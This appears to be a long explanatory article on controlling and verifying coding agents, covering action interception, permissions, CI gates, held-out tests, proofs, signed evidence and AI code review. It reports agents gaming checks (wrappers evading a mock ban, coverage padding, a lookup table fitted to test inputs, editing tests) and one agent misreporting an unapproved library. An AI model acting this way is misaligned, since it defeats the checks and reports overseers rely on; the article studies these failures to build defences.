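| Tool selection | It chooses the database tool |
| Argument generation | It fills in the command and the address |
| Action commit | The command is about to take effect |
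| Output return | The result comes back to the agent |
| Audit emission | The system seals a record of the decision |

At these points the system can allow an action or respond in one of six other ways. It can pause the run while it rechecks the agent's authority, or escalate the decision to a person. It can narrow the agent's permissions for the rest of the run, or modify the command, for example by replacing the live address with the test one. It can defer the deletion until a backup has finished. It can also roll back an action that has already happened, if that action can be reversed.

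Tallam applies the design to a coding agent that can read code, propose changes, run tests, open pull requests and trigger a deployment. Reading code and running tests have small consequences, so the system records them but doesn't interrupt them. A deployment changes what customers use, so the system stops it at action commit, the last point at which it can prevent the action without undoing anything, and escalates it.

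Letting an agent read a secret is risky if the agent can also publish what it reads. For example, an agent may have a legitimate need to read a secret to configure a service, and a separate legitimate need to open a pull request in a public repository, where it could expose the secret. The reasoning plane keeps a record of the session, so it can allow either step alone but block the two together.

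Approval is tied to a capability, such as changing production, rather than to a command name. One rule is meant to cover changes made by shell command, API call or migration. Somebody still has to work out which capability each action needs, which is hard when an agent runs a script it has just written. A stray token like the one at PocketOS could also bypass the identity plane, so the system would have to intercept the request or block the route to the hosting company.

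The evidence so far concerns the policy engine, the part that computes decisions. Tallam built a version of it with simulated agents and planes. It computed the correct permissions in all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the delegating agent did not have. Average decision times ranged from about 5 to 15 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the time even a quick agent action takes. A basic version of the tamper-evident log caught only 88.2% of deleted records because it could not detect missing entries at the end. Regularly certifying the end of the log raised this to 100%.

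These results show that the engine follows its own definitions quickly, but not that a company could write the right policies for it or that it would stop incidents in a live system, which Tallam has not tested. The attacks that Tallam replayed through the engine also do not include an unauthorised deployment. Nearly all existing harnesses allow a check when a tool call is about to run, but few expose the agent's plan beforehand. A system that can intervene only at action commit covers one of the seven points and would miss a harmful combination until the final step. Even a complete system would only keep the agent within its authority, so it would not stop bad refund code that the agent is allowed to write.

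### What tight limits cost

Some faults appear only in production. Suppose the shop sends a double refund only when the payment provider is slow and the order predates a database change made three years ago. The test environment has a few hundred tidy orders and a payment provider that always responds immediately. An agent confined to that environment can run the refund code repeatedly without seeing the fault, and may report that everything works.

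A read replica would let the agent find the old order but not change it, though it would also expose customers' names and purchases to the agent. Replacing the personal details with invented ones protects customers, but it can remove the unusual data that causes the fault. A temporary copy of production, like the one Replit offers before publishing, is better for testing a migration. Even a perfect copy of the data will not trigger the double refund unless the shop also reproduces the provider's delays.

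Developers who find a limit too inconvenient may remove it. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepts the reasons for separate databases but finds the separation annoying during rapid development. One reply suggests pointing production at the development database, which would bring back the setup that exposed Lemkin's data.

Limits can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Tallam cites results for CaMeL, a defence that restricts where an agent may send data it has read. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks, agents completed 77% of them with CaMeL and 84% without it. Those are not coding tasks, so the drop in completed tasks at the shop could be larger or smaller.

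Asking a person to approve an action instead of refusing it avoids some of that loss, but people who get frequent requests start approving them without looking. Tallam recommends measuring the share of actions that go to a person and keeping it within a target range, because a very low share may mean that dangerous actions are going through without review. For the refund task, the shop could let the agent rebuild its test database without asking and require approval only for actions that affect real orders or money.

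## Automatic checks that block a change

An agent that stays within its permissions can still write refund code that pays a customer twice. The gates in the pipeline are meant to stop such code, and most of them are deterministic.

Anyone who doubts the result of an automatic check can run it again. An auditor can look up the rule that applied on the day and work out why a change went through. An agent might persuade a colleague or another agent that a failure doesn't matter, but it can't change a test runner's result by arguing.

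A deterministic gate can still enforce a rule that isn't quite what the team meant. Sharma and Garrote's *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed* describes how a Salesforce team tried to stop agents from using mocks in tests. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment provider that always reports success. Asking agents to avoid mocks worked only some of the time, so the team added a gate that failed any build containing one. But an agent may get past such a gate by writing a thin wrapper that does the same job as a mock under another name. Similarly, if a gate requires tests to run more of the code, an agent may add tests that run the extra lines without checking what they do.

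### Compilers and architecture rules

A compiler turns source code into a program that can run. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler lists the errors instead. Many compilers also check types, the declared kinds of value that each part of the code accepts.

Suppose the refund function expects an order number and then an amount in pence, and the agent swaps them. If order numbers are text and amounts are whole numbers, the compiler rejects the change. If both are whole numbers, the code compiles, and a £40.00 refund on order 5012 becomes a £50.12 refund on order 4000. If the shop declares a separate type for money, the compiler will always reject the swap. However, ordinary type declarations can't express the rule that a customer should get the money only once.

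Architecture rules govern which parts of the codebase may use which others. The check compares the connections between files with a list of permitted ones and fails the change if any connection isn't on the list. OpenAI's internal product, the one with a million lines of agent-written code, uses custom checks of this kind. The shop might allow only its payments module to contact the payment provider. If the agent makes the support page call the provider directly, the check reports the file and blocks the merge. It would still pass code in the payments module that refunds the wrong amount or duplicates the price calculation.

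### Tests and the oracle problem

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The gate passes if every result matches. For refunds, a test might create a £40 order, request a refund and check that exactly one request for £40 reaches the provider's test service.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, gives an example in which a payment service sometimes delivers the same notice twice, which would make the code charge the customer twice. The agent adds a check on each delivery's ID and writes a test that sends a duplicate within the five-second retry window. The test passes, but it would also pass if the program deleted IDs after a minute, and then a duplicate that arrived an hour later would charge the customer again.

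A test gives repeatable results only if everything that affects it stays the same. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails in an identical environment is flaky, and teams learn to ignore it. The environment can also change. In one of Hua's cases, a test suite gave nine failures and ten errors in a restricted sandbox, but seven failures and twelve errors in an external one. Hua could not establish the cause because the records didn't show whether anything else had changed between the runs. To reproduce a result, teams need a record of the environment as well as the code.

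Knowing what result to expect is harder. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and the test oracle problem is that a reliable one is often missing. The rules of a programming language are the oracle for a compiler. A refund on a partly shipped order has no oracle until somebody at the shop decides what the customer should get. Until then, a test that the agent writes can only confirm that the code follows the rule the agent picked, because such tests inherit whatever the agent misunderstood, as Sharma and Garrote note. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that experts get oracles wrong too.

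#### What gets past a good test suite

Even a fairly good test suite regularly lets faults through. If agents submit 1,000 changes, 200 of them defective, and the tests catch 75% of the defective ones and reject no good ones, then 50 of the 850 changes that pass are defective.

- The tests reject 150 defective changes and miss 50.
- The 50 pass along with the 800 good changes, so 850 changes pass in all.
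- Of those that pass, 50 / 850, or about 6%, are defective.

In general, if *N* is the number of changes, *d* the share that are defective and *c* the share of defective changes that the tests catch, then

defective changes that pass = *N* × *d* × (1 − *c*)

share of passing changes that are defective = *d*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *dc*)

An escape is a defect that passes every check and is found only after merge or release. If tests were the last check, all 50 could become escapes. Doubling the output to 2,000 changes would leave the share at 6% but double the number to 100. A dashboard that tracks the percentage would show no change, while the people who handle incidents would have twice as much work. To keep the number at 50, the tests would have to catch 87.5% of the defective changes instead of 75%.

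### Tests that agents write

The obvious way to catch more errors is to have agents write more tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied whether writing more tests is associated with better work in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, all using mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that lets the model decide whether to write tests.

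How often a model wrote tests was a poor guide to how many tasks it solved. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and created new test files in only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them in 97.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most, 74.4%, and created them in 83.6%.

The content of the files helps to explain this. An assertion fails if a condition is false, whereas a print statement only displays a value to the agent. In the tasks it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on average about 20 print statements and 5 assertions. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more print statements than assertions. Much of this testing helped the agent find out how the program behaves, but it left few conditions that a gate could enforce.

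Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of the models. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 began doing so in 93.2% of tasks and used about 20% more output tokens. It solved 359 of 500 tasks, the same number as before. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. When asked not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. None of these differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the tests were useless. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and the data for Kimi are compatible with a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

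The study measures whether writing tests helps an agent finish its current task, not whether those tests would catch a mistake in somebody else's change six months later, which is what an organisation wants from a permanent test suite. How an organisation uses the tests also matters. In *SWT-Bench* (2024), researchers kept only the fixes that made a previously failing, agent-written test pass. This doubled the fixes' precision, which is the share of kept fixes that were correct. Such a filter can also discard a correct fix when the agent's test is wrong.

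In 2023, Meta tried filtering tests written by language models. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, TestGen-LLM, which used the models to add cases to tests that people had written. Each new test had to build, pass on all five runs, and increase coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. In later use, engineers accepted 73% of the tool's recommendations. The models were weak by today's standards, but the filter still makes sense because an organisation can discard three quarters of the tests a model writes and keep a useful remainder.

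Because of the oracle problem, the tool couldn't tell whether a failing generated test was wrong or had found a bug, so the filter discarded it. Alshahwan and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted tests that protect existing behaviour. If the shop's refund code already paid twice, a generated test that expected one payment would fail and be discarded, while a test that expected two would pass. If that test entered the suite, the gate would block any change that fixed the bug.

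### Mutation testing and held-out tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would notice a mistake. A program makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing "less than or equal to" with "less than", and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If a test fails, the suite has killed that mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, and the suite has a gap. The result is a score:

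mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants created − mutants that behave exactly like the original)

The refund code might allow a refund only if the amount is less than or equal to what the customer paid, and a mutant might change that condition to "less than". A test that refunds £15 of a £40 order passes on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test that refunds the full £40 fails on the mutant and kills it. A gate could block a change unless the tests kill at least 80% of the mutants in the lines the agent changed. Sharma and Garrote report that mutation testing exposed real defects that their suite had missed, though they give no numbers. Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time because the suite may have to run again for every mutant, and somebody has to decide which survivors are harmless.

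Mutation testing can't find a rule that is missing from the code. If the agent wrote no code for partly shipped orders, there is no line to alter. It also doesn't check whether the expected results are correct, so tests that pass only when a double payment is made can get an excellent score.

 

An agent that can see the tests may also fit its code to them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls code "visible-test overfitting" when it depends on the specific inputs, file names or settings in those tests. In one case, an agent working on Carbon, a date-handling library, added a branch to fit a setting in one of the tests. Agents can also alter the tests themselves if they have permission to change them.

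Held-out tests are the usual answer to overfitting. The agent being judged can neither see nor edit them, so it can satisfy them only by building software that behaves as the specification requires. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used such tests to measure how much visible ones overstate. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time and the held-out tests combined them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test used all three in one query. The written specification already required every combination, and a reference program passed both sets. The researchers then computed

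gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in task size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). One agent asked to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest ones may do better than these results from May 2026, but no model in the study had a gap of zero. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap.

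*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the intended work. An agent may have tried honestly to make two features work together and failed. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and hidden test results a measure of reward hacking, but that is too strong for many of the failures. The shop's gate should refuse the refund code in either case.

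The shop could let its agent see separate tests for refunds, discount codes and split deliveries, and hold out a test that refunds one item from a discounted order sent in two parcels. The held-out test should live outside the agent's workspace and return as little detail as possible, because an agent that receives a full error message after every attempt can gradually fit its code to the hidden tests. Somebody still has to know the correct refund to write the test. Hua wrote held-out checks for a fault in a real product, 35 for the server and 38 for the interface, and two separately built fixes passed them all. One of the fixes still showed "clarification needed" on a page after the user had answered the question, a state that none of the 73 checks covered.

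### Security scans and policy as code

A pipeline usually runs at least three kinds of security scan. Static analysis checks the code, without running it, for dangerous patterns, such as text from a customer going straight into a database command. A dependency scan checks the software's outside libraries against a list of known vulnerabilities. A secret scan looks for passwords and keys. The organisation decides how serious a finding must be to block the merge. According to Bhati, GitHub can run all three scans on changes from its own and other companies' agents before the pull request is final. GitHub reports that these scans have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since 2025, but that count doesn't include any the scans missed.

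In the refund change, a secret scan would catch a live payment key that the agent had pasted into a test file. The static analyser could flag an unsafe database query. Neither is likely to detect that a customer can request a refund on somebody else's order, because the faulty code looks normal and the missing rule is specific to the shop. A dependency scan can find only vulnerabilities that have already been published.

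Scans can also reveal errors in an agent's account of its own work. In the *RAILS* example, the agent adds an unapproved library and gives a misleading report of what it did, but the recorded change to the list of libraries shows the addition. A rule against adding libraries without approval could block the change automatically.

Rules like that are called policy as code. The gate receives facts about the change, such as the files it touches, the approvals it has and the environment it is meant for, and returns "allow" or "deny" along with the rule that applied. The shop could require that any database migration come with a script to reverse it and an approval from the head of orders. The gate can check that the script exists, but not whether it would restore the data. It also depends on an accurate description of the change. If the policy protects a folder called "payments" and the agent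 puts refund code in a folder called "support", the payment rules won't apply to it.

### Machine-checked proof

Tests try some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Somebody first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do. A person or an agent then writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows. For an order on which the customer paid *p*, with refunds *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the shop might want to prove that

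*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *p*

for every possible sequence of requests, including duplicates and requests that arrive at the same moment. No finite set of tests can establish that.

A program that never refunds anybody also satisfies the formula. The shop would have to add that every valid request leads to a refund and then define "valid", which again raises the question of the partly shipped order. Proof removes doubt about whether the code meets the specification, but people still have to choose the specification.

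The proof must also cover the code that actually runs. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) shows how a pipeline can help check this in software that saves a task's progress so that it can continue after an interruption. Each time someone uploads new code, the pipeline checks that the proved version of one core function matches the shipped version line by line. For a larger part of the system, a program instead checked six conditions in every one of a finite model's 414,675 states. The paper lists what remains unproved, including the link between the main model and the compiled program, and the layer through which Python programs use it.

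Proofs also rely on assumptions about the outside world. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) reports a proof, written in the proof language Lean, about an abstract model in which the behaviour of the processor and operating system is assumed. *Mechanizing Typed Regulatory Actions for Security Tokens* (2026), which concerns software that applies financial regulation, proves a limit of its own method. The same inputs can correspond to different facts outside the program, so nothing in the program can establish which facts are true. For the shop, a proof can show that the code refunds £40 when the warehouse reports a returned jumper, but not that the parcel contained a jumper.

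Proving code correct is worth the effort when the code is small and stable and a mistake in it could do a lot of damage. The code that limits total refunds is a good candidate, but the layout of the refund page isn't.

### Evidence for one exact version

Test results, like the approvals at MewDesign, are valid only for the version of the code that was checked. An agent's report that "all tests pass" may be wrong ten minutes later if the code has changed.

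Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) built *Proof-or-Stop*, a system that treats such reports as claims. A change can move to a state such as "tested" or "ready to merge" only when the system has fresh evidence that it can check mechanically. The system ties this evidence to hashes of the state of the source code, the policy in force and the set of commands that the checks run. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. If the code, policy or commands change, the hashes no longer match and the evidence is stale. The refund tests must therefore run again after an edit to the code, and also after the shop adds a security scan to its policy or removes a test from the command.

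Pang and colleagues state the general rule for their own system. A stage may close only if

for every required claim *q*, there is a record *e* with *e*.claim = *q*, *e*.version = the current version and *e*.result = pass

A test result can be unreliable even when its recorded version matches the code. In the MewDesign system, the code could still change in the short interval between the check and the recorded result. Files outside the fingerprint can also affect the result. For example, Git leaves out files that a project tells it to ignore, and a leftover settings file among them can make a test pass in the agent's workspace. The pipeline should therefore run the tests on a clean copy of the named version instead of accepting results from the agent. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, would attach every later record of the run to a claim, so that a checker could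 see what the agent did after the test.

Huang and colleagues tested whether somebody could fake the evidence by tampering with stored receipts offline in 18 ways. The system rejected all 18 kinds. The test assumes that the signing key and the machine that holds it are safe. An attacker who controls that machine could sign a false receipt that looks valid. Huang and colleagues use "proof" to mean evidence that the gate accepts, not a demonstration that the program is correct, so even a badly chosen test can produce a genuine receipt.

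Hua built similar receipts and signed them on a machine outside the agent's sandbox. The receipts expire within an hour and also record a fingerprint of the environment, which would help when results differ between sandboxes. In drills, the system rejected expired receipts and those for altered code. But the fields Hua lists don't identify the policy or the set of checks, so it's unclear whether a receipt issued before a rule change would still be accepted.

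### When the check is a language model

Ordinary code can't easily judge whether a refund page misleads customers or whether a change is riskier than it looks. A language model can try, but it may give different answers to the same question. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, uses language models in a set of checks called Golden Gate. Some of these checks can block a merge, and Cazalet explains in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code* how a check qualifies to do so.

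The team first backtests the check by running it on merged pull requests. Each check runs at least three times on the same set, and only findings that appear in a majority of the runs count as stable. The team tests at least five repositories and has a sample of the findings independently audited. The check then needs 95% precision, meaning at most one in twenty of its stable findings is a false alarm. It starts in advisory mode, where developers see its comments but can still merge. After it starts blocking merges, they can still override it.

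The team held back one check, meant to spot changes with system-wide effects, because it flagged so much routine maintenance that its precision was only 45% on 75 pull requests. The checks in production ran about 77,000 times in 30 days, and developers rejected fewer than 0.5% of the findings as false. The true share of false findings could be higher, because developers may fix a harmless finding when that is quicker than disputing it.

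Cazalet gives no miss rate. Precision is the share of findings that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the check finds. A check that raises 20 findings, 19 of them real, has 95% precision, but if the changes it checked contain 200 faults, it has missed 181 of them.

Nor does the majority vote make a check more accurate in every case. If a false alarm appears independently in each run with probability *p*, the chance that it appears in at least two runs out of three is

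3*p*² − 2*p*³

A false alarm that the model raises in 10% of runs survives the vote only 2.8% of the time. A mistake that it makes in 90% of runs survives 97.2% of the time, so the vote makes that mistake more consistent. A real fault that the model notices in 40% of runs is reported after the vote only 35% of the time. A repeatable check can still be inaccurate. For example, a gate that approves every change always gives the same answer, even when the change is faulty.

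Whether a check is deterministic matters less than how often it is wrong and whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Cazalet writes that "trust governance has to be deterministic by definition", and a stronger form of the idea holds that a non-deterministic component can never be trusted to control another one. But companies already rely on human reviewers, who are not deterministic either, and judge them by what they catch. Storing a language model's first answer and returning it every time would make the model repeatable without improving the answer.

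In 1,800 trials with planted problems, Huang and colleagues found that a simple loop with a limited computing budget ended 31 times with work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened 14 times when they added a reviewer whose verdict was only advice, and twice when the system enforced the review as a gate, at nearly the same cost as the advisory review. The experiment used 24 tasks and one family of models, and the failures were rare throughout, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Proof-or-Stop's project page also describes a set of problems found while the team used the system on its own code. Independent review found 93% of them while the author's tests were passing. That doesn't show how many faults the tests had already stopped, but it suggests that deterministic checks aren't the only ones worth having.

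Ordinary code should enforce the review requirement by checking that a review of the current version took place and ended in approval, and by blocking the merge otherwise. The control would be much weaker if a model could decide to skip the review. The judgement within the review can vary, provided the organisation has measured how often it is wrong.

A low rate of false alarms is important because most of the changes that reach such a check are good. Of the 850 changes that passed the tests in the earlier example, 50 were defective. Suppose a model catches 40% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 800 good ones. It finds 20 bad changes and raises 40 false alarms, so its precision is 33%. To reach MuleSoft's 95% precision with the same 20 catches, it could raise only one false alarm in 800 good changes. A check that only comments on changes can be useful at a much lower precision, as long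 as developers still read the comments.

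## Review of code by other agents

Each of MuleSoft's checks tests for one kind of problem. A review agent reads a whole change and reports any problems it finds, which used to be a colleague's job. If agents review code well enough, the shop could let one agent write the refund code and another approve it, without a person reading it.

### How a review agent works

A review agent is usually built like the agent that wrote the code. It receives the proposed edits, their title and description, and a copy of the repository. It may also receive standing instructions. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation of a service that reviews pull requests on GitHub, explains that a team can keep these in a file called REVIEW.md, where it defines which faults count as serious, limits the number of minor comments and lists things to check every time. A shop, for example, might write that any code that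 moves money must be safe to run twice.

The agent then explores the codebase. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) logged every step that ten models took while reviewing code. Most runs began with the list of edits and the version history. The agents then mainly read and searched files, which took about three quarters of their turns, and ran code in only 8%. On the refund change, an agent might search for every place that uses an order's status and find that the warehouse program has no rule for "refunded".

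Anthropic's code review service runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. It then checks the suspected faults against how the code behaves, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, uses a coordinating agent that starts up to seven specialist agents, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each specialist's instructions include a list of things not to flag, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a summary of the company's own post. The coordinator reads the source code to verify the findings and drops the false ones.

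A reviewing agent's verdict can be advisory or can block a merge. Anthropic's service never blocks a merge itself, but it publishes the number of findings at each severity, which a customer's pipeline can use to block the merge. Cloudflare's coordinator can approve a change or withdraw approval. Cloudflare's agents may flag violations of a new engineering rule as soon as people approve the rule, but they can block a change over it only after the rule moves to a separate "enforced" status. Qodex, which sells a review agent, makes its reviews advisory by default. If a customer turns on blocking, only findings that the agent has verified can stop a merge.

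#### When the review is missing or malformed

An AI review sometimes fails because the model times out, the account reaches its spending cap or the pipeline can't read the output. These failures are easily mistaken for reviews that found no problems. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, audited the records of an experiment on AI review and found 14 failed sessions, nine of them with unreadable output, that had been recorded as reviews with no findings. The same error can occur in a pipeline. Anthropic's count of findings is on the last line of the output, and if that line is missing, a poorly written script may record zero serious findings.

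Anthropic marks a failed or timed-out review as "neutral", so the merge can go ahead. Qodex does the same when its own infrastructure breaks, but fails the check if the agent ran out of budget or steps before finishing. Letting the merge proceed is fine if the review is only advisory, but if the merge requires the review's approval, a missing or unreadable verdict should block it. The pipeline can retry the review once or twice before sending the change to a person. Under this rule, an outage at the model's provider holds up every merge, so the organisation also needs a named person who can approve an urgent fix.

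### Monperrus's argument

Martin Monperrus, who studies software engineering at KTH in Stockholm, thinks agents should replace most human review. His paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) draws on existing evidence for three premises and presents no new experiment.

The first premise is that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost and higher volume. Researchers usually list four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge through the team, and keeping everyone aware of changes to the code. As evidence that agents can find defects, Monperrus cites studies of automated reviewers and the rise in agents' scores on SWE-bench, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But agents on SWE-bench start with a report of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported. The premise is most convincing for style and least convincing for spreading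 knowledge. An agent can write a good summary of each merge, but the team learns something only if people read it. Monperrus concedes that informal conversation would suffer and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

Monperrus's second premise is that human review of agent code gives little assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing a subtle error, and the reviewer approves them because the code looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus relies on a 2015 Microsoft paper that concluded that reviews rarely find deep bugs. That paper is about people reviewing other people's code, so it can't show that review has become worse since agents arrived, but it does undermine the idea that human review was ever reliable.

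Thirdly, Monperrus argues that human review cannot keep pace. Developers at large companies already spend 10–15% of their hours reviewing code, a change often waits more than a day for a useful comment, and agents lengthen the queue. This is hard to dispute, but Monperrus exaggerates in calling agent reviews "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable". Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, which is still far less than a day, and a model can give a different answer the next time.

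The case for having agents review code depends partly on whether people review it poorly, but mostly on whether agents find defects. Even if people are poor reviewers and too slow, agents may not be good ones.

Monperrus would also have people review high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal accountability. The paper's conclusion adds changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The refund change moves money and raises the unanswered question about partly shipped orders, so Monperrus would probably send it to a person too. The dispute is about everyday work: small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactors (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does). Monperrus considers an agent's approval sufficient for these.

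### Testing the argument on known bugs

CRBugBench, a benchmark Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests how well agents find defects when they review code. It has 1,800 tasks, each built around a change that introduced a bug people later found and fixed. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source repositories on GitHub and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

Half of the GitHub tasks use bugs that people caught before the merge. The researchers collected review comments that the developer had acted on, sampled 8,639 discussion threads, and had a language model discard comments about style, naming and similar matters. The other half use bugs that were merged unnoticed. For these, the researchers started from later bug fixes, found the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and had a model check that this change had caused the bug rather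 than just tidied the code around it. They checked 40 of the resulting bugs by hand and judged 37 real and possible to detect.

The review agent gets the repository as it stood at the time, with all later history deleted, and nobody tells it that there is a bug. Three models from different companies then vote on whether any of its findings matches the human account of the bug. The researchers also labelled 40 reviews themselves, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the vote. The main score is recall at five, the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the agent's first five findings.

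| Model | Caught by people before merge | Found after merge | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |

The first and last rows are only five months apart. The newest models in the study date from July 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best reviewers can probably do better than 71.9% now.

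I think the best evidence for Monperrus's view is that Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that human review had missed, for about three dollars each. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. Out of 100 known bugs, half from each group, human review would miss 50, Opus 5 alone would miss 28, and the two together would miss 18.

The figure of 18 depends on people continuing to review as carefully as before once an agent works beside them. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment that casts doubt on this. Expert developers who received reviews written by a model found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

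The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet. Both people and agents would look worse if it could.

On the private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. A reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs in the GitHub tasks from the edits alone, compared with 22.8% in the private tasks. The researchers calculate that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Private code may also depend on knowledge missing from a model's training data, whereas the model may well have seen a popular open-source project, perhaps with the fix. The shop's code is private too, but much smaller than those two repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files, so its results could fall anywhere between the GitHub and private results.

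#### False alarms

Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and CRBugBench checks only whether one of them matches the known bug. The others could be real faults, matters of taste or the reviewer's mistakes. Every task contains a bug, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would report a serious bug in a change that has none.

Language models are known to raise false alarms when reviewing code, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they frequently judge correct code to be in breach of its requirements. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured both defect detection and the usefulness of comments on 174 changes with known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judged it by whether developers liked its comments would have thought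 it a good reviewer despite the defects it missed.

The best agents in that study found about a third of the defects, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, not decide whether code is merged. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5.2, so the one-third figure is out of date. Language models also did the scoring, and the one the researchers tested against three developers matched the majority on only 71.7% of 60 comments. The gap between useful comments and found defects is too wide for this disagreement to explain.

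### Which changes and bugs are hardest

Yang and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a code change alters the odds that an agent finds a bug in it, with the other characteristics held constant. If an agent would normally catch a bug 72% of the time, the chance drops to about 60% when the change is one standard deviation larger. If the change is instead the same size but fixes a bug rather than adding a feature, the chance drops to about 57%, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. If an agent catches a bug that is visible in the edits 72% of the time, it would catch an otherwise similar bug that requires knowledge of other files, the project or the running program about half the time.

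Changes that mix several kinds of file were also harder to review. Agents found severe bugs more often than minor ones and were weak on usability. Compared with agents, people did relatively better on maintainability and worse on severe bugs, which is a reason to use both. Repository size made no measurable difference.

The refund change has most of the features that make code difficult to review. It combines payment code, a migration and a pipeline file, and its worst fault may be in warehouse software that the agent never edited. Splitting it into three pull requests would make each one easier to review, but none of them would include the warehouse code.

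Agents that miss a bug have usually opened the right file, and they often read the faulty line without seeing what is wrong with it. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. Running the code might help. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the other models, and this helped it find a few bugs that they missed. In one task, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on them and showed that the program failed on most pages of a certain type.

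### What more effort buys

The researchers also tried several ways of spending more on a review. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over both groups of GitHub bugs:

| Change to the reviewer | Known bugs in the first five findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for comprehensive findings | +5.3 points | 0.9 times |
| Second agent improves the first review | +2.2 points | 2.1 times |
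| Three reviews by the same model, merged | +3.5 points | 3.6 times |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | +4.7 points | 5.5 times |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | +2.5 points | 3.5 times |
| Lead agent hands parts of the review to helpers | +1.2 points | 3.6 times |

Changing the prompt produced the largest gain and slightly lowered the cost. The standard prompt limits the models to important findings, so they leave out some correct suspicions. The new prompt led to longer lists, but these did little harm because the models rank findings well. When they found the known bug, it was among their first three findings 89% of the time.

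The same prompt did not help Opus 5, which already reports more by default. A team that tuned its prompts for last spring's model may therefore be using instructions that no longer help.

Increasing the amount of reasoning, the text a model generates for itself before it answers, improved results the most but also added the most cost. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from about 36% at its lowest reasoning setting to 57% at its highest, at 23 times the cost. At a high setting, Luna still found 78% as many bugs as Opus 5 for 21% of the cost, which could make it suitable for reviewing small, simple changes.

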